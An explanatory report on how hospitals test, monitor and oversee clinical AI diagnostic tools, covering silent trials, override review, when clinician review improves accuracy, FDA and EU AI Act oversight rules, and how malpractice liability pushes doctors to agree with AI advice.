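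Silent trials are also a good time to look for missing inputs. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends measuring how often data are missing or unavailable, and how often the model is used on patients it was not designed for. A hospital can add a simple test of whether a tool reads blanks as negatives by running complete records through it three times each, with an important finding marked present, marked absent and left blank. If "blank" and "absent" always give the same probability, the tool is probably treating unasked questions as if the answer were no.

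A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians will catch the tool's errors, because clinicians don't see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that such a trial also cannot directly establish whether the tool saves work or reporting time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that silent trials vary widely in method and lack formal guidance. Project CANAIRI, an international group, is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, told mivision that silent trials should eventually become mandatory.

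### Once clinicians are using it

Hospitals that review only overrides will miss the errors that clinicians accepted. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong. Clinicians override 40 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. A review of the 60 overrides would make clinicians' judgement look good, since two-thirds were justified, but it would not reveal the 60 errors among the 940 suggestions they accepted. A random sample of 100 accepted suggestions would contain about six of these errors.

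To identify wrong diagnoses that clinicians accepted from the tool, reviewers need to know what the patient turned out to have. They can start with patients whose diagnosis changed later or who came back unexpectedly, but should also sample others, because many errors never lead to a return visit. If clinicians recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's, reviewers can check whether they switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Reviewers will miss unrecorded findings if they rely only on the notes, so for some patients they need to ask the clinician or the patient.

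The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend regular testing, a dashboard of results, and a process for reporting errors to managers and suppliers. They want hospitals to make more frequent checks on tools that affect clinical decisions than on administrative tools, and to have suppliers tell them about changes that might require an extra check. They also encourage hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation, so that others can learn from them. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification covers how a hospital manages AI and does not certify any product.

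Updates need separate checks because staff may not notice them. The Australian Commission warns that a tool's functions can expand without notice, for example when software that writes up consultations starts to recommend tests. Patient results can take a long time to reveal a problem. If an update lowers a tool's sensitivity from 80% to 65%, a clinic with ten confirmed cases a month would have six or seven detected instead of eight, a drop that could easily be chance. A hospital can detect the problem faster by running a fixed set of vignettes before and after each update and checking whether the same change in a finding still moves the probability by the same amount.

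Official guidance leaves much of the detail to hospitals. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) found that reviews widely recommend monitoring, but standards for what to measure, how often to review it and when to act remain incomplete. Little direct evidence exists about how hospitals monitor tools in practice or decide to retire them.

Clinicians also need practice without the tool, which will sometimes be unavailable. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* (2026) raises the concern that clinicians could become good at operating AI but lose the habit of thinking independently. The Polish colonoscopy study gives this concern some support but did not test a remedy. A reasonable precaution is to have clinicians regularly diagnose past cases with known outcomes, so that no current patient loses the tool's help. The findings in these cases would be incomplete, so that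 clinicians practise asking questions as well as interpreting answers.

### Time and alert fatigue

If the six steps take five minutes per patient, a physician who sees 25 patients a day would need more than two hours to do them for everyone. Doing them for one patient in ten would take about 12 minutes, but someone would have to choose which patients. It is sensible to choose those for whom the physician disagrees with the tool, a missing finding could change the treatment, or nobody has ruled out a dangerous disease. No trial described here has tested these criteria as a set, and they miss patients for whom the physician and the tool make the same mistake.

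Using a tool can add time even without extra checks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. Prof. Valmed saved physicians time, but careful checking would reduce that saving.

Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI help. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. With so few cases, the comparison is only descriptive.

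Every new prompt also competes with existing alerts for clinicians' attention. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommend adjusting thresholds, ranking alerts by urgency, and suppressing them when they add nothing, such as while a team is already resuscitating the patient. Suppression needs care because it can also silence correct alerts, as in the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues. Another option is to have someone else review the model's output first, as in the Sepsis Watch system, where a rapid-response nurse decides whether to escalate it. Nguyen and colleagues report that patients received antibiotics sooner with this system.

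Clinicians cannot fully check every output of a sepsis model that scores each patient every 15 minutes, nor can a clinical officer with a full waiting room fully check every result. A single clinician also cannot determine how much weight an image model gives each feature. In these settings, patients depend more on the hospital's testing and monitoring, and a small clinic may need its supplier or a larger health system to do that work. In an emergency, treatment comes first, but the physician can usually still look for the most important missing finding. Checking the 82-year-old's legs, for example, would take a few seconds.

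## Should the clinician have the final say, and what does the law require?

The checks in the previous section apply when the tool advises and the clinician makes the final decision. Critics of this arrangement point out that the clinician can reject the tool's correct diagnoses as well as its wrong ones.

### The arguments on each side

Sivanathan and colleagues oppose autonomous triage, in which a language model decides how urgently a patient needs care with little or no involvement from a clinician. They accept that the models have enough medical knowledge, and they do not object to tools that advise clinicians. They argue that autonomous triage could miss warning signs, and that doctors build a useful history by asking questions. They cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three language models from 2024 named the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given a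 prepared description, but in fewer than 34.5% when participants described the problem in conversation. Participants who used a model did no better than those without AI.

Someone must also be accountable for the decision. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, opposes licensing AI as a physician. One doctor interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said of prescribing that "it's still 100% on me".

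The case for leaving some diagnoses to the tool comes mainly from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz report an experiment in which AI predictions did not reliably improve radiologists' diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray, and so counted some of the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for a similar separation of roles in the journal *Radiology* in 2025.

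The same experiment also supports the other side, because radiologists did better when they had background information about the patient, which the AI lacked. Each side could be right for some patients.

### When review raises accuracy

Whether a clinician's review helps depends on four quantities:

- *a* is the tool's accuracy, the share of patients it diagnoses correctly.
- *s* is the share of the tool's errors that the clinician rejects.
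- *c* is the share of those rejected errors that the clinician replaces with the right diagnosis.
- *f* is the share of the tool's right answers that the clinician replaces with wrong ones.

The tool is wrong for a share 1 − *a* of patients, and the clinician corrects *sc* of those errors, so review gains (1 − *a*)*sc*. It loses *af*, the right answers that the clinician spoils. Accuracy after review is therefore *a* + (1 − *a*)*sc* − *af*, which is higher than *a* only if:

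- (1 − *a*)*sc* > *af*, or equivalently *f* < *sc*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*

Suppose clinicians reject half of the tool's errors and get 80% of those patients right, so that *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 patients | Errors corrected | Review helps if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 160 | 27% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
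| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

If a tool is right 60% of the time, clinicians can wrongly overrule a quarter of its correct answers and still improve overall accuracy. That limit falls to one in 250 when the tool is right 99% of the time.

Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA, the system that answers questions about skin disease, allows the same calculation for real physicians. If the published counts cover every answer, CORA was right in 644 cases and wrong in 92, an accuracy of 87.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong. They would have matched CORA's accuracy if they had ended up with a wrong answer in 31 of the 644 cases it got right (4.8%), but they did so in 67 (10.4%). Their final accuracy was better than their accuracy alone but below CORA's. However, the physicians had no patient to examine, so they could not use the advantage that Sivanathan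 and colleagues consider most important.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose the tool is 90% accurate and clinicians wrongly change 8% of its correct answers. Per 1,000 patients, they correct 40 of its 100 errors and introduce 72 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86.8%. But review is clearly worthwhile if each corrected error was a missed brain haemorrhage and each new error only leads to an unnecessary scan. If each corrected error would have done ten times as much harm as a new one, review prevents 400 units of harm and causes 72. Review does more harm than good if clinicians tend to dismiss the tool's warnings about rare emergencies.

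A tool that gets 90% of complete cases right may get only 60% right when an important finding is missing, which raises the limit on *f* from 4.4% to 27%. But a missing finding can also lower *s*, because a clinician who has only the information given to the tool has little reason to reject its answer. If clinicians reject only a tenth of the errors, the limit at 60% accuracy falls to 5.3%. A clinician who examines the patient's legs therefore adds much more than one who reads the same incomplete record.

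### Dividing the cases

If review helps some patients and harms others, a clinic could have clinicians review only some cases. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients have complete findings, and the tool is right for 95% of them. The other 300 lack an important finding, and the tool is right for 60% of them. In both groups, clinicians correct 40% of the tool's errors and change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

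| Who decides | Right, complete findings | Right, missing finding | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 665 | 180 | 845 |
| Clinician reviews everyone | 646 | 219 | 865 |
| Clinician reviews only patients with a missing finding | 665 | 219 | 884 |

Dividing the cases gives the best result here, but only because the clinic knows which patients belong in which group. One way to sort patients is by the tool's confidence. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters above a confidence threshold and 87.0% of those below it. The threshold separated easier cases from harder ones, but the study included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so it left out the patients who most needed sorting. The study also measured agreement with clinicians, which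 cannot show that the system is right when the clinician is wrong.

Confidence is a particularly poor guide if the tool treats unasked questions as negative answers, because its confidence may then be highest for patients with the least complete records. A clinic would do better to require both high confidence and a record of every finding on a set list before the tool can diagnose without a clinician.

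Autonomous diagnosis already exists for at least one narrow task. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. The patient's diabetes is already known, and the system looks for one condition in a standard image. Utah announced a limited pilot in January 2026 in which software from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, but renewing a prescription doesn't require a new diagnosis.

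Research on broader systems has kept clinicians closely involved. AMIE, a conversational system from Google, interviewed 100 urgent care patients before their appointments. Staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, a physician supervised each conversation and could stop it, and the system only suggested diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician. Because of these precautions, the study did not test autonomous care. Another system reportedly outperformed physicians on emergency cases, but it got the patients' histories from discharge summaries that clinicians had written.

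In September 2026 the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, published a model bill for American states. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the bill would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI, without human supervision of each case. A company would first get a two-year provisional licence, and could get a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

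The bill addresses accountability, since the company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who relied on its service. A weakness of its performance standard is that a system could match a prudent clinician on average by doing very well on complete cases while failing many patients whose findings are missing.

### The American test of independent review

US law does not directly decide whether the clinician or the tool has the final say. It makes clinicians' ability to review a recommendation part of the test for whether software is a medical device. The FDA updated its guidance on this test in January 2026. Diagnostic software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

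1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

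An X-ray classifier therefore remains a device however well it explains its results. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device, so a fully autonomous diagnostic tool cannot use this exemption. A device can still be autonomous, as IDx-DR is, but it is subject to FDA oversight.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state which inputs the software needs and how to obtain them, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected values, which is the part of the guidance most relevant to incomplete findings. A screen that reads "leg swelling: not recorded" gives the clinician a reason to check that "pneumonia, 70%" alone would not. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can use other methods if clinicians can still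 independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

Software can meet the condition even if clinicians don't do what it enables them to do. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the heat maps exposed the model's flaw but did little to reduce the harm. The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient, which a language model's written explanation may not reveal.

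Under its new guidance, the FDA is more lenient with tools that give only one answer. Such an output would normally fail the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance's examples include a tool that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This exception is risky if the tool itself determines which diagnoses are improbable, especially if it treats missing findings as negative.

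Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act quickly. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may escape enforcement, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours does not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

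The rules for language models may change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor the tools, while device makers want to avoid extra monitoring that does not reflect a product's risk.

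### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight more directly. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

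European law classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess it. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that EU negotiators settled this in May 2026, after device makers had sought different treatment. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents the industry, had wanted the requirements to apply only through existing device law, to avoid two sets of obligations.

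The oversight duty does not apply to these devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields. Emergency triage systems are among those listed, so the earlier date may apply to some of them. Meanwhile, diagnostic devices must still comply with the EU's medical device rules.

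Even in 2028, Article 14 will not require a clinician to approve every diagnosis. It requires that someone be able to override the system, but doesn't specify how often they should or address whether their overrides improve the result. Unless a hospital also measures *s* and *f*, it could comply while its clinicians accept nearly every error.

### How liability encourages agreement

A doctor's right to override a tool is worth less if overriding it makes the doctor more likely to lose a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on experiments with mock jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

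Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality, which in one case was bleeding in the brain. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
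| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | 73% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate, so these figures don't reliably predict verdicts. But the differences between conditions suggest that a correct AI warning makes a missed diagnosis look worse.

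The mock jurors saw only cases where the radiologist was wrong. A doctor who rightly overrules a false alarm is unlikely to end up in court, so overruling an AI carries legal risk but little legal benefit. A radiologist who thinks an AI's warning is false can reduce that risk by agreeing with it or ordering another scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that this could lead to more defensive medicine, with extra tests that raise costs and worry patients. Agreeing can also harm patients directly. The patient in the brain case had stroke symptoms and received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. If an AI falsely reports bleeding and the radiologist agrees, a patient who needs t-PA may not get it.

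A larger study from the United States and Germany suggests that AI also affects how people judge treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and a hospital AI had recommended one or the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. They included German physicians, who represented the experts German courts appoint to assess such cases.

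| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Each row compares ratings of the same treatment with and without the AI's support. Among American adults, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it made a clear difference only for the nonstandard dose (0.76 points), and among other German adults only for the standard dose (0.30 points).

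Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong legal incentive to accept AI advice that matches standard care, but more freedom when it doesn't. Their evidence comes from one imaginary case about treatment, and they excluded more than a third of the participants in each group for reasons such as failing attention checks. Every patient in the study had also been harmed, but a doctor deciding whether to follow a tool has to consider how likely harm is as well as how a court would judge it.

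This pressure to agree matters most for patients with missing findings, because it makes clinicians defer to the tool where their own observations are most useful. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose fear of a lawsuit makes clinicians correct half as many of the tool's errors and overturn half as many of its correct diagnoses. This would prevent about ten wrong diagnoses among patients with complete findings, where review does harm, but add about 20 among patients with a missing finding.

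### Records, workflow and who else should pay

Doctors may be able to reduce the penalty for disagreeing with an AI by forming an opinion before they see its result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment by Bernstein's group with 282 participants, based on the same missed brain bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result visible, 75% of participants sided with the patient. This fell to 53% when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The second reading made the radiologist look more careful, even though the diagnosis was still wrong. Because forming an independent opinion also meant reading the scan an extra time, the study cannot show which of the two made the difference.

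A record of that first opinion could therefore protect a doctor in court as well as help the hospital find errors. Sánchez recommends that clinicians also record why they accepted or rejected a tool's advice. Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. But one of the ten doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* feared that recording whether they accepted or rejected the advice could affect their liability. All ten worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could count as negligence.

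Giving clinicians the final say can also protect a tool's developer. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause is reasonable if the doctor can check the tool's findings, but harder to defend if the tool used incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis that the doctor could not see. The AMA warns about this situation.

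In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. If a hospital, insurer or supplier requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

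Increasing doctors' liability may not steadily reduce their use of AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which doctors earn money by using a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. Doctors overuse the tool for that group when liability is low and underuse it when liability is moderate. When liability is high, the developer makes the tool as accurate for that group as for other patients, and doctors overuse it again because it carries less legal risk. This theoretical result depends on how doctors are paid and how developers respond.

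The AMA's proposal could also strengthen the incentive to agree with the tool. If the law protects a doctor who follows a tool's wrong advice but not one who reasonably overrules it, agreeing becomes legally safer for the doctor, even when the doctor has seen a finding that the tool lacks. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving the same protection to a doctor who examines the patient and records the reason for an override, even if the override turns out to be wrong.
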